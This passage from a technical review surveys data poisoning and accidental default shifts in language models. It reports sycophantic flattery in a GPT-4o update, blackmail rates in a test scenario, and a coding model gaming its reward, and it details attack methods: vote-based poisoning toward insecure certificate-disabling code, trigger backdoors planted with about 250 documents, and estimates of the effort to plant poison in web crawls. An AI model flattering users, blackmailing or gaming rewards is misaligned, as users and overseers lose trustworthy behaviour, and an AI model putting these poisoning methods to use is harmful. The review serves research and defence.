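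The main measure is also narrow, because it relies on questions that have the model name a favourite in a few words. A small shift shows most clearly on such questions, but few users ask an assistant for its favourite religion. The high rates do not measure how often the same models would praise Reagan in a history essay.

### Rival explanations

The effect crosses model families so easily that it probably works differently from subliminal learning through numbers. A commenter on *subliminal learning across models*, an earlier post about the work, preferred to call it "subtle generalization" and keep "subliminal learning" for effects that stay within one model.

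One explanation for these shifts is that the answers still contain hints that the filters missed. Conmy (2026), in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, questions whether the filters caught indirect associations, such as between London and rain. Feng and colleagues searched the published Catholicism data for such hints and found that about one example in 200 contained a word such as "grace", "reverence" or "discernment". When they had a newer model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, apply the original judging instructions to a sample, it rejected about half of the examples that contained such a word and 2% of the others.

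They then had the same teacher write a new dataset and used Gemini as the filter. At rank 1, students trained on this dataset named Catholicism about half as often as before, which suggests that leftover hints account for a good part of the effect. The result comes from one training run per setting, and it is unclear whether the remaining half depends on still fainter hints or on something else.

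The original researchers similarly suggest that large models may share associations between an entity and certain habits of wording or framing, because they all learn from much the same human text. This would explain why the preference transfers between model families, why it grows when the teacher's responses are less constrained, and why it persisted despite filtering and paraphrasing of the data. The two accounts differ mainly in how visible the hints are. Nobody has yet identified the features that carry the preference.

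The researchers also tested whether a steering vector could produce the same effect, as one might expect from Blank and colleagues' account of subliminal learning. They derived one from a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model by comparing its activations on 500 prompts with and without the favourable instruction. They had the steered model write 10,000 answers, without removing any that mentioned the target. Much of this text praised the target openly, yet Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2 students trained on it named the target or something closely related in under 20% of cases in most settings, which the researchers call confusing.

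One possible explanation for this result is that both students here were different models from the teacher, so any traces specific to the teacher would have had little effect on them. Steered teachers did transfer preferences reliably in *Subliminal Steering*, but that work follows the subliminal learning design, in which the student normally starts from the same model as the teacher.

A single vector may also be too simple to capture this kind of preference. Feng and colleagues examined how many independent directions in a student's weight changes carried the effect. For a cat preference learned from numbers at rank 8, keeping only the strongest direction in each matrix reduced the share of cat answers from 62% to 55%. For a preference for Catholicism learned from the Phantom Transfer data, the share fell from 54% to 8% with only the strongest direction kept, and to 29% with the strongest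 two. This comparison is only suggestive, because directions in the weights are not steering vectors. Neither explanation accounts for why open praise had so little effect.

### Traits inherited without an attack

Developers routinely train models on text from other companies' models, and the habits of those models can be passed on in the same way. Conmy had existing models answer 20,000 ordinary prompts, without instructing them to favour anything, and fine-tuned models from other families on the answers.

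One teacher was Gemma-3-27B, which tends to express distress when users keep telling it that it is wrong, and its student was a Qwen model. Conmy removed the roughly 1,000 answers in which a judge found any negative emotion, but the student still expressed more distress than one trained on a Llama model's answers. Removing another 1,000 borderline answers only lowered the student's average distress score from 0.68 to 0.63 on a scale of 0 to 10.

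A second test concerned political facts. The teacher, Qwen3.5-9B, often denies documented events that are sensitive in China. The student, a small Llama model, denied about 1% of these events before training on the teacher's answers and about 35% afterward. A filter for topics sensitive in China had removed only four of the 20,000 examples, so the student must have learned the denials from answers about other things. However, later work by colleagues of Conmy suggests that general political content may be responsible.

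The third teacher, Gemma-4-31B, almost always resorts to blackmail in a test scenario where it handles a company's email and discovers an affair. An Nvidia Nemotron model did so in about 5% of trials before training on the teacher's ordinary answers and 26% afterwards. The same training produced almost no blackmail in a Qwen model. Deleting the 4% of examples that involved role-play left the Nemotron model's rate unchanged. When another model rewrote those answers instead, the rate fell to 8.7%.

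Replacing or adding answers also worked better than deletion in the political test. Conmy added 660 questions about China with honest answers from a different model, and the share of facts that the student denied fell from over 30% to about 5%. These answers gave the student clean evidence on the exact subject where its default had shifted, so only someone who already knew what had changed could use this remedy.

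## Shifts through user feedback and training accidents

Some developers train a chatbot on users' reactions to its answers, so its users also supply training data. A user can try to change the chatbot's defaults by voting for false answers, and many users together can change them by accident when they vote for answers that flatter them. Developers also shift defaults by accident when they design rewards badly or don't check their data.

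### How votes change a model

When a chatbot shows two answers and asks which is better, the result is a record for preference training: a request x, a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) compares the model in training, π, with a frozen copy from before training, π₀. For any answer y, let

r(x, y) = log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)],

which is positive if training has made the answer more likely. Training then reduces the error

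−log σ(β [r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]),

where σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that limits how far the model moves from the frozen copy. The error falls as the preferred answer gains on the rejected one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two answers start out equally likely and training raises the difference between their r values to 2. The preferred answer is then e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the other.

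A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single answer. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) trains on such votes directly, making approved answers more likely and disapproved ones less likely. A developer can also turn votes into one of several reward signals that score the model's responses, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes for ChatGPT. Both methods change weights that all users share, so one person's vote can affect the answers others get.

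Users sometimes reward answers that a developer doesn't want. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reproduces a real conversation in which a user got past a model's safety training and then praised the harmful answers. Training on that praise would encourage more harmful answers.

### Votes for invented facts and insecure code

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested what an attacker could do with only an ordinary user's access. Earlier attacks on preference data, such as those in *PoisonBench*, assume that the attacker supplies both the responses and the labels. An ordinary user chooses only the request and the vote, because the model writes the responses.

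The attacker therefore has to get the model to write the planted answer sometimes but not always. If the model never wrote it, the attacker would have nothing to approve, and if it always did, approval could hardly make the answer more likely. The researchers asked the model to choose at random between a normal answer and a planted one, then approved the planted answers and disapproved the normal ones. In tests of the random-choice prompt, GPT-5 gave the planted answer 43% of the time, Qwen2.5-7B 47% and Zephyr-7B 68%.

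In the main experiments, the researchers trained Zephyr-7B with KTO and LoRA on 2,000 rated answers. They made 200 of these to imitate an attacker's votes and took the other 1,800 from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They then asked the model about the same subjects without the instruction to choose at random.

One target was an invented animal called a wag. In 5% of multiple-choice tests before training, the model picked the claim that wags exist. After training, it did so in 51%, or in 65% if the poisoned requests had also included a question such as what a wag is. For false financial news, such as a sudden fall in the stock market, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%.

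These falsehoods rarely appeared when the model had to answer in its own words. With up to 5,000 training examples, up to 40% of them poisoned, it went back to what it had learned in pretraining. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, 16% of its answers contained the planted content. The same training method was much more effective when the researchers put false answers to ordinary questions directly into the training data, which a user can't do. The model then repeated them in 93% of open-ended answers. The user's attack seems to be weaker because a preference learned under the random-choice instruction carries over only partly to ordinary questions.

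Insecure code carried over much better. The researchers voted for Python code that switches off the check on a website's security certificate, which exposes the connection to anyone who can intercept it. With 200 poisoned examples, the model chose the insecure version in 53% of multiple-choice tests and wrote it in 60% of open-ended tasks. The 60% is more informative, because a model with no preference would score 50% when choosing between two versions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening something a model already does is easier than making it accept a new claim, and unpoisoned models do often write insecure code. But their examples of a poisoned request and a test request both concern the same cryptocurrency exchange, so the habit may not extend to code that contacts other websites.

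The attack was weaker with DPO. The researchers report a rate of 11% for the planted answer in multiple-choice tests and 5% in open-ended ones. They call this comparable to KTO, but even if the 11% is an increase over the original model, it is far smaller than the 46-point increase that KTO produced with the same data. The model's score on a short test of general knowledge did not change much in any of these experiments.

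### Safeguards that the experiment left out

The simulated developer trained on every vote it received. A real developer could limit how many votes count from each account, discard near-identical requests, or ignore votes on answers whose wording the user dictated. Ignoring those votes would probably block the attack as published, because each poisoned request contains the planted answer or an instruction to produce it. A developer could also combine votes with other reward signals, as OpenAI does, and test the model before release. Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they couldn't evaluate. No later published test appears to add such safeguards.

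The experiment also had little clean evidence to compete with the poisoned examples. With 100 poisoned examples about financial news and 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false claim in 73% of multiple-choice tests. The researchers suggest that the ordinary votes didn't cancel the poisoned ones because the ordinary votes were about other things. A real chatbot's ordinary votes would also be about other things if the subject were an invented animal, but many people ask about the stock market, and some of them would vote against a false report.

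### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people and encouraged their anger and rash decisions. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the change on too much emphasis on short-term feedback. It also said that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

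The fuller account published on 2 May describes several changes that OpenAI combined after each had looked beneficial in separate tests. They included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, and changes involving the model's memory of earlier conversations and more recent training data. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check, and that the votes probably increased the flattery because users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer.

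OpenAI's standard tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. A small number of users also tried the model and seemed to like it. That trial relied partly on the same kind of votes as the new reward, so it was poorly suited to showing that the votes were misleading. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results from users.

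By Sunday 27 April, the company had concluded from early use and feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy and block future releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when trials with users went well.

The previous version was less sycophantic, which is good evidence that the update caused the problem, but it doesn't show which part of the update was responsible. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and doesn't describe retraining the model without the votes, so the votes probably contributed, but this is unproven.

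### Habits that rewards taught by accident

Training on a reward can also teach a model behavior that the reward's designers never considered. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the makers of the coding tool Cursor train their Composer model on users' responses to its work and release a new version as often as every five hours.

At first, the team discarded any training example in which Composer made an invalid call to a tool, such as a malformed command to read a file. Broken calls were therefore never penalised, and Composer began to make them on tasks where it was likely to fail. The team fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Later, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward penalised bad code but not code it hadn't written. The team noticed a fall in the share of responses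 that contained edits and changed the reward. The company attributes each habit to a particular flaw in the reward, but doesn't describe a controlled comparison. Such a short training cycle can spread a bad habit to users within hours and deliver the correction as quickly.

In the best-documented case, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). It rose further with GPT-5.4. OpenAI found that a "Nerdy" personality, which users could select, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of goblins. That works out to about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

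Investigators then compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to outputs with either word. Because this comparison holds the task fixed, it is fairly direct evidence that the reward favoured the words.

Mentions also increased by nearly the same proportion during training when the Nerdy instructions were absent. The poisoned poem-writing models in *PoisonForge*, by contrast, rarely used the planted words in other tasks. Goblins may have spread because OpenAI reused the model's own outputs for supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons in similar roles.

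OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, and the habit grew stronger in that model even though it never had the personality. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding agent, Codex, to suppress the habit. The evidence that the habit spread beyond the personality is weaker than the evidence about the reward, because it rests on trends during training, not on a model trained without the reward.

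### Outdated functions and library versions

Models can also learn a poor default from data that was correct when it was written. When a software library's maintainers deprecate a function, they tell programmers to stop using it and often plan to remove it. For example, the maintainers of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, deprecated torch.gels in favour of torch.lstsq in 2019, and torch.lstsq in favour of torch.linalg.lstsq in 2021. Code on the web still uses all three.

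Wang, Huang and colleagues (*LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, 2024) gave seven models 28,125 unfinished Python functions from public code. Where a model used either a deprecated function or its replacement, it used the deprecated one in 25% to 37% of cases. This rate depended heavily on the surrounding code. It was 70% to 90% when the original programmer had used the deprecated function and 9% to 18% when they had used the replacement. About a third of the prompts came from outdated code, so a different mix would have given a different overall rate.

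The researchers attribute the habit to old code in the training data, but their evidence is indirect. They found thousands of uses of deprecated functions in public repositories, which are a major source of training data, but did not compare models trained with and without them. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) later used further training to make three small models stop using such functions. Functions deprecated after a model's training data ended were considerably harder to remove than those deprecated before. This fits the explanation, since data collected before the deprecation would contain little that favoured the replacement.

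Leading models still have trouble with functions that change between library versions. Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on three Python libraries in *LibEvoBench*. GPT-5.5 scored 92.3% on functions that stayed the same and 86.1% on those that changed, and the gap was widest for the newest versions. Telling the models which version to use didn't help, but describing the required function raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points. The main tests allowed no tools or extended reasoning. An agent could look up the documentation, but Cipollone and colleagues point out that it may not if it doesn't recognise that a function has changed.

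Models can also default to outdated versions of a library. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten models write code for 1,000 programming questions and state which version of each library to install. The models favoured versions released 9 to 31 months before their training data ended. In 37% to 56% of the tasks where a model named versions, at least one version had a publicly catalogued security flaw. In most of these cases, the flaw was public before the training data ended.

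The models tended to choose the same few risky versions, which the researchers attribute to a bias in the training data. Older releases have had more time to appear in tutorials and project files, so a model that picks the versions it saw most often would choose outdated ones even without an attack. Asking the models to choose safe versions didn't meaningfully help, but giving them a suitable version from an outside source greatly reduced the number of known flaws.

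### A scanning error that became a scientific term

"Vegetative electron microscopy" is not a real technique. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr, 2025) traces the phrase to two papers from the 1950s. Software that digitised them joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. The phrase appeared again in Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, apparently because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. By April 2025 it was in 22 papers. Springer Nature had retracted one of them over several concerns, including its peer review, and a correction to another changed the phrase to "scanning electron microscopy" (Retraction Watch, 2025).

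Snoswell and colleagues gave language models passages from the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense phrase, while the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 also produced it. The researchers concluded from public information about the models' training data that Common Crawl was the most likely source.

The history of the phrase is well supported, but the link to Common Crawl is inferred from models that also differ in many other ways, including size. A model that completes a passage from the original paper may only have memorised it, and might still give the correct term to a researcher who asks for help describing a microscope.

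### Removing the suspected data

Researchers can test a suspected cause directly by removing it and retraining the model. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* did this with OLMo 2 7B, which began to comply with some harmful requests during DPO training after previously refusing them. Goodfire used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to find the preference records most likely to be responsible. Removing those records and retraining significantly reduced the behaviour, which is stronger evidence of a cause than any of the commercial cases provide. The test was possible because the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes OLMo's training pipeline, so outsiders can change one part and compare the result with the official model.

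The same approach often fails for more ordinary defaults. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee tried to remove habits that OLMo picked up in supervised fine-tuning, such as using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue, leaning liberal and telling users that their feelings are valid. They used many methods to find the responsible examples, but deleting the examples these methods found usually had little effect. Perhaps the remaining examples each teach a little of the same habit. Deleting examples also did little to remove the inherited traits that Conmy studied.

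### Accident or attack

Suppose a coding model starts to switch off certificate checks more often. An attacker may have voted for such code, as in *LLM Hypnosis*. Honest users may have approved it because switching off the check makes a connection error disappear. Or the model may have learned it from old code on the web. In each case, training has raised the probability of the same line, so the model's default alone doesn't show whether anyone intended the change.

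Hundreds of approvals from a few new accounts in the developer's voting records, all for almost identically worded requests, would suggest an attack. Approvals spread over thousands of unrelated projects would suggest an accident. Neither pattern is conclusive, because an attacker can use many accounts and a group of enthusiasts may vote alike without meaning harm.

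## How much data a shift needs

New examples, whether added by an attacker or by accident, shift a default only if they outweigh what the model would otherwise learn. Researchers have changed models with as few as ten poisoned examples, and some have used as many as a hundred million poisoned tokens. Much of this range comes from differences in how much clean data influences the same default.

### A counting model

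Suppose a training set contains n clean examples that bear on a choice, such as which encryption mode to use, and a share q of them favours the option that an attacker wants to plant. The attacker adds m examples that all favour it. If the model's probabilities simply match the proportions in its training data, the planted option's new share is

(qn + m) / (n + m).

This is a simplification, because real models do more than count examples and need repeated exposure to learn some things.

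If q is 2%, the attacker needs 9,600 poisoned examples to reach 50% when n is 10,000, but only 96 when n is 100. In the formula, n includes only the examples that bear on the choice, so trillions of tokens about other subjects would not change how many poisoned examples the attacker needs.

A newly invented trigger has n = 0, because no clean text contains it. The formula then gives 100% even with a single poisoned example. In practice one example is not enough, but the formula shows why ordinary text might do little to dilute a backdoor.

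A small change can also flip a model's usual answer if two options start out nearly level. Suppose 4,900 of 10,000 clean examples favour the planted option and 5,100 favour its rival. Adding 201 poisoned examples raises the planted option's share from 49% to just over 50%. A model that always gives its most probable answer would then switch completely, while one that samples answers according to their probabilities would hardly change.

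The brand experiments by Graf and colleagues started close to a tie. Their largest clean model assigned a higher probability to the answer favouring the planted brand 52.5% of the time. Small changes in probability could therefore have produced much of the measured increase.

We can roughly check the formula against an early attack on code completion. Schuster and colleagues added 800 files that select ECB to a corpus in which about 56 repositories chose a mode for AES, and GPT-2's average probability of ECB rose from 7.8% to 88.2%. The formula gives the same result if n is about 117, a plausible two or so examples per repository. But the same files never made ECB the top suggestion of the other model they tested, Pythia, so the shift must depend on more than the proportions in the data.

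### Why 250 documents can be enough

The best-known figure comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, half of them on about 20 tokens per parameter. In that half, the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The planted behaviour was to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

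The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and worked at every size with 250. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is high when a text's tokens are hard to predict. A rise of 50 already means visibly degraded text, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest.

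Charts published by Anthropic, which took part in the study, show that the models behaved normally until they had seen between 100 and 250 poisoned documents, and then changed abruptly. The counting model has no such threshold, but it does fit the finding that the change came after roughly the same number of poisoned documents when the researchers halved or doubled the clean text for the two smaller model sizes.

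The team found the same pattern with a different behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. They resumed pretraining a 6.9-billion-parameter model and varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. Here too, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than the amount of clean data, which they varied from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Formulas they fitted to these results imply that a training set a hundred times larger needs only about three to five more poisoned examples, but they caution that other formulas could fit the same results.

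The mix of examples in the fine-tuning data helps explain why clean examples mattered so little. For each poisoned example, the researchers included one harmful request without the trigger, paired with a refusal. All the other clean examples were harmless instructions, so adding more of them didn't give the model any more examples of how to respond to a harmful request.

Clean examples had a much larger effect when they directly opposed the planted behaviour. In GPT-3.5, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough to make the switch to German work more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. Further fine-tuning on about 100 German questions with English answers then cut the success rate below 30%. Coming last gave these examples an advantage, but there were far fewer of them than the tens of thousands of unrelated examples that had made little difference.

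Training settings also changed the number of poisoned examples needed. Raising GPT-3.5's learning rate sixteenfold cut the number needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. In Llama, poison placed at the start of fine-tuning lost nearly all its effect after 100,000 clean examples. The number is therefore "near-constant" as the amount of clean data changes under a fixed procedure, but 250 may not be enough under a different procedure.

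It is also unclear whether 250 documents would be enough for more complex behaviours. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a behaviour with a file path containing a particular company's name as the trigger and running an attacker's command on the user's computer as the response. They poisoned 0.1% of 100 billion pretraining tokens, or 100 million tokens, and then used clean data to turn the models into command-line agents.

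The 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 13.1% for the 0.6-billion-parameter agent. Both were trained on the same amount of text, so the amount of poison does not explain the gap. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the larger agent's rate was only 10.5%.

The attack still worked some of the time at a poison rate of 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, which is close to the 420,000 tokens in the 250 documents. A similar amount of text can therefore have some effect on an agent, but the 92.7% result used 200 times as much.

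### When clean examples compete

*Phantom Transfer* reports an apparently opposite result. It trained Gemma 3 models on clean answers mixed with answers from a teacher model that favoured Catholicism. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean answers worked as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean answers. Both were 40% poisoned, so the effect depended on the proportion of poisoned answers, not their number.

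The counting model can account for both results. The teacher's preference shows only in faint features of its wording, which could appear in an answer to almost any instruction. Every clean answer is therefore an example of the same choice made without the preference. If q is close to zero, the formula is approximately m / (n + m), which is the poison rate. With a new trigger, n is zero, so the amount of clean data has no effect.

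The formula predicts the size of an effect less well. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment from *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* in which a quarter of the training data came from a teacher without the preference. This nearly eliminated the transfer, although the formula would give the preference a 75% share. The formula also overestimates the effect in PoisonForge. The training sets there contained no clean poems, so the formula gives 100%, but the mean success rate was 38.8%.

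General damage to a model also depends on the poison rate. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a share ε of pretraining tokens and found that perplexity on clean text rose by roughly Cεᵃ, where C and a varied with model size and training time. Perplexity measures general quality, so this result doesn't show how much poison would make a model prefer one brand.

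### Count or rate for brand preferences

Graf and colleagues reported their brand results by poison rate. They trained every model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so we can also calculate the amounts of poisoned data.

Two models trained on similar amounts of poisoned data shifted by similar amounts, even though their poisoning rates differed tenfold. The 65-million-parameter model was trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens at a rate of 0.01%, and its preference for the planted brand rose by 9.5 percentage points before fine-tuning. The 709-million-parameter model was trained on about 284,000 at a rate of 0.001%, and its preference rose by 11.1 points. At ten times these rates, the two models were trained on 2.6 million and 2.8 million poisoned tokens, and the increases were 18.6 and 17.6 points.

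Other pairs match less well. The 150-million-parameter model at 0.01% saw about 600,000 poisoned tokens and its preference rose by 16.0 points, while the 1.3-billion-parameter model at 0.001% saw about 520,000 and its preference rose by 11.2 points. Overall, the number of poisoned tokens predicts the shift in these base models better than the poisoning rate does.

This is surprising if the brands appear throughout ordinary web text, because a corpus ten times larger should contain about ten times as many clean examples. Perhaps few web pages compare Citroen with Renault directly, so there was little clean text to counteract the poison. Or larger models may learn more from each poisoned example, which would offset the extra clean text.

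The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because model size and corpus size increased together. Souly and colleagues partly avoided this problem by also varying the amount of clean text for models of the same size. Repeating this test with a brand preference would show more directly whether the count or the rate matters for triggerless poisoning in pretraining.

The shifts also levelled off. The 1.3-billion-parameter model's preference rose by 18.7 points at a poisoning rate of 0.01% and by 19.0 points at 0.1%, to about 71%. In the counting model, ten times as much poison would push the share further towards 100%. One possible reason for the plateau is that the test used new questions, and a preference learned from 40 repeated answers may not carry over to all of them.

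### Clean data that strengthens a backdoor

Clarke and colleagues found that clean data can strengthen a backdoor, whereas both results so far suggest that it either weakens poison or leaves it unchanged. They told a teacher model to answer in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. The same model, without the instruction, produced the clean lists for users with other names or no name.

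After training on 5,000 poisoned lists alone, a student based on Qwen3-8B never answered Michael in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists, the student answered him in German in 72.0% of responses and still answered other users in English. Longer training does not explain the difference, since students trained on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps stayed at 0%. Students trained on 100,000 poisoned lists never exceeded 4.0%.

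The effect depended on the trigger. When the researchers removed the names from all the examples, German answers disappeared in all nine settings they tested, including some where the rate had exceeded 90%. The clean data also had to resemble the poisoned data. Replacing all the clean lists with general instructions and answers reduced the rate of German answers to 0%.

Clean data did not make up for too few poisoned lists. With 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned lists had no effect, 500 produced German in 18.0% of answers to Michael, and 1,500 produced it in 70.0%. The 500 poisoned lists had an effect when each training step used 128 examples, but not when it used 64 or fewer.

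The researchers explain the result with ridge regression, a statistical method that gives each feature a weight and penalises large weights. The two features are the task of continuing a list and the name Michael. In the poisoned data they always occur together, so either could explain the trait. The penalty favours the task because the task is a much larger feature of the input and so needs a smaller weight. An ordinary chat with Michael doesn't involve number lists, so the trait does not appear there. When the data also includes clean lists, the task sometimes occurs without the trait, which leaves the name as the explanation.

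With m poisoned and n clean examples, the share of the trait that appears in a chat with Michael is

L = 1 / [1 + c/m + c/(a + wn)].

Here *w* measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The penalty acts like *a* extra examples of the task alone and *c* extra examples of the name alone, all without the trait. The researchers assume that *c* is much larger than *a*.

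With a = 50 and c = 1,500, the formula gives 3% for 5,000 poisoned lists alone. Adding 100,000 matching clean lists raises this to 76%, while adding unrelated clean data (w = 0) leaves it at 3%. These figures are close to the measured ones, but the researchers chose the constants for illustration, so the agreement is not an independent test of the formula. The formula also does not explain why another model, Gemma-3-4b, learned the backdoor from 50,000 or more poisoned lists without any clean data.

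Adding clean data also strengthened the shift outside subliminal learning. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 600 requests from a user named Michael, answered with outdated bird names, and 8.1% of its answers to Michael on other subjects then showed a 19th-century persona. Adding 20,000 requests from other users, answered with current bird names, raised this to 71.9%. The model that judged the answers was lenient. When a person checked a sample of answers from another model, Gemma, that the judge had counted as showing the persona, only 55.5% showed a coherent one. In a small image classifier, adding clean digits raised the success rate of a planted error from 9.8% to 60.5%.

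In triggerless poisoning, no trigger distinguishes the poisoned examples from clean examples of the same task, so the clean ones mostly contradict the poison. Clean examples from other subjects might still strengthen it. Clarke and colleagues suggest that when a student model learns from several specialised models, one model's subject could act as a trigger for that model's unwanted traits. Their experiments used only names, system prompts and image patches as triggers, so this remains a hypothesis.

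### Documents per false fact

For false facts, the number of documents has been harder to link to an effect. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) wanted a model for safety tests that would believe any fact stated in a special part of its prompt. In one experiment, they trained Qwen3-8B on documents written as if 40 false facts were true, and stated the relevant fact before each document. They then put 80 other false facts in the prompt and counted how often the model acted on them without citing the prompt as its source.

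The untrained model did so in 8% of answers. The rate was 21% after training on either one or ten documents per fact, 28% with 100 and 32% with 500. The paper's text gives 8% as the result for one document, but its table shows that this is the untrained model's rate. The first 40 of the 20,000 documents, one per fact, therefore produced more than half of the total increase.

The extra documents taught the model a habit of trusting that part of the prompt, which may take only a few examples. The test facts were never in the training data, so this result doesn't show how many documents it takes to plant a falsehood. To plant particular facts in the weights, Sutradhar and Roger trained separate models, each on 10,000 documents about a single fact. They used these models for comparison and did not look for the smallest number of documents that would work.

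Training on a wider variety of facts had a clearer effect. In a separate test with 100 documents per fact, belief in new facts rose from 9% in the untrained model to 65% with 100 training facts and 86% with 10,000. Someone planting a general habit might likewise gain more from varied examples than from many versions of one example.

### The studies compared

The first three rows of the table cover backdoors, and the rest cover triggerless poisoning. Rates are the share of tokens for pretraining and the share of examples for fine-tuning.

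| Study | Stage | Poison count | Poison rate | Competing clean evidence | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Pretraining | 250 documents (420,000 tokens) | 0.00016% to 0.0035% | None for the trigger | Gibberish after the trigger at every model size |
| Hu and colleagues | Pretraining | 100 million tokens | 0.1% | Probably little | Command produced at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts (4B model) |
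| Clarke and colleagues | Fine-tuning | 5,000 examples | 4.8% | 100,000 similar examples without the trigger, which strengthened the effect | German answers to Michael rose from 0% to 72% |
| Graf and colleagues | Pretraining | 520,000 tokens | 0.001% | Web text about the brands | Preference up 11.2 points, or 2.3 after fine-tuning (1.3B model) |
| *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* | Pretraining | About 1 million tokens per comparison | About 0.001% per comparison | Web text about the products and facts | Preference up 0 to 25 points |
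| Alber and colleagues | Pretraining | 2,000 articles (1 million tokens) | 0.001% | Other text about vaccines | Harmful content up 4.8% |
| PoisonForge | Fine-tuning | 10 examples | 1% | None from the target task | Planted item in 38.8% of poems on average |
| *Phantom Transfer* | Fine-tuning | 2,000 or 4,000 examples | 40% | 3,000 or 6,000 clean answers | Similar at both counts |

The table can't be used to rank the attacks by strength, because their effects are on different scales. The 0.001% in three of the triggerless rows reflects the rates that researchers chose to test and, for the product and factual comparisons, how many subjects shared the poison, so it isn't a known threshold.

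### From token shares to web pages

A share of tokens is a poor measure of how much work an attacker would have to do. Neither team measured that work directly, but combining the figures from their studies gives a rough estimate.

The 1.3-billion-parameter model in Graf and colleagues' experiment was trained on about 52 billion tokens, 0.001% of which is 520,000 tokens. Their planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, so an attacker would need about 10,000 comments to reach that share. If each attempt to plant a comment on a randomly chosen page has a 0.13% chance of getting it into the corpus, the attacker would have to try about 8 million pages. Getting 250 documents in at the same rate would take about 190,000 pages.

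Most of this difference comes from the length of each item. The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens, as much text as 34 short comments, and the total amounts of poisoned text differ by only about a quarter. But the 0.13% estimate comes from short comments, and a moderator or filter might well treat a comment of 1,680 tokens (about 1,260 words) differently. Anthropic makes a related point about page counts, which is that an attacker who could guarantee one page's inclusion in the corpus could simply make that page longer.

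An attacker who posted only on pages with comments would need far fewer attempts. Graf and colleagues' figures imply that each comment would have roughly a 4% chance of being included. Getting 10,000 comments included would therefore take about 260,000 attempts, and getting 250 documents included would take about 6,300. Both estimates assume that the page accepts the post and that no moderator removes it before a crawler arrives.

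For a larger corpus, the number of attempts depends on whether the attack requires a fixed number of poisoned tokens or a fixed share of the corpus. Suppose a developer trains on 10 trillion tokens. If 520,000 poisoned tokens are still enough, the attacker needs the same 8 million attempts on random pages. If the poison has to make up 0.001% of the corpus, the attacker needs to get 2 million comments into it, which takes about 1.5 billion attempts.

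## Whether the lack of a trigger makes detection harder

Most tools for detecting poisoning come from research on backdoors. A trigger keeps a planted behaviour out of ordinary tests, but it also makes the model answer the same request differently depending on whether the trigger is present. Triggerless poisoning creates no such difference within the model, so a tester has to compare the suspect model with another model, or with some idea of how a normal model would answer.

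### Searching for a trigger

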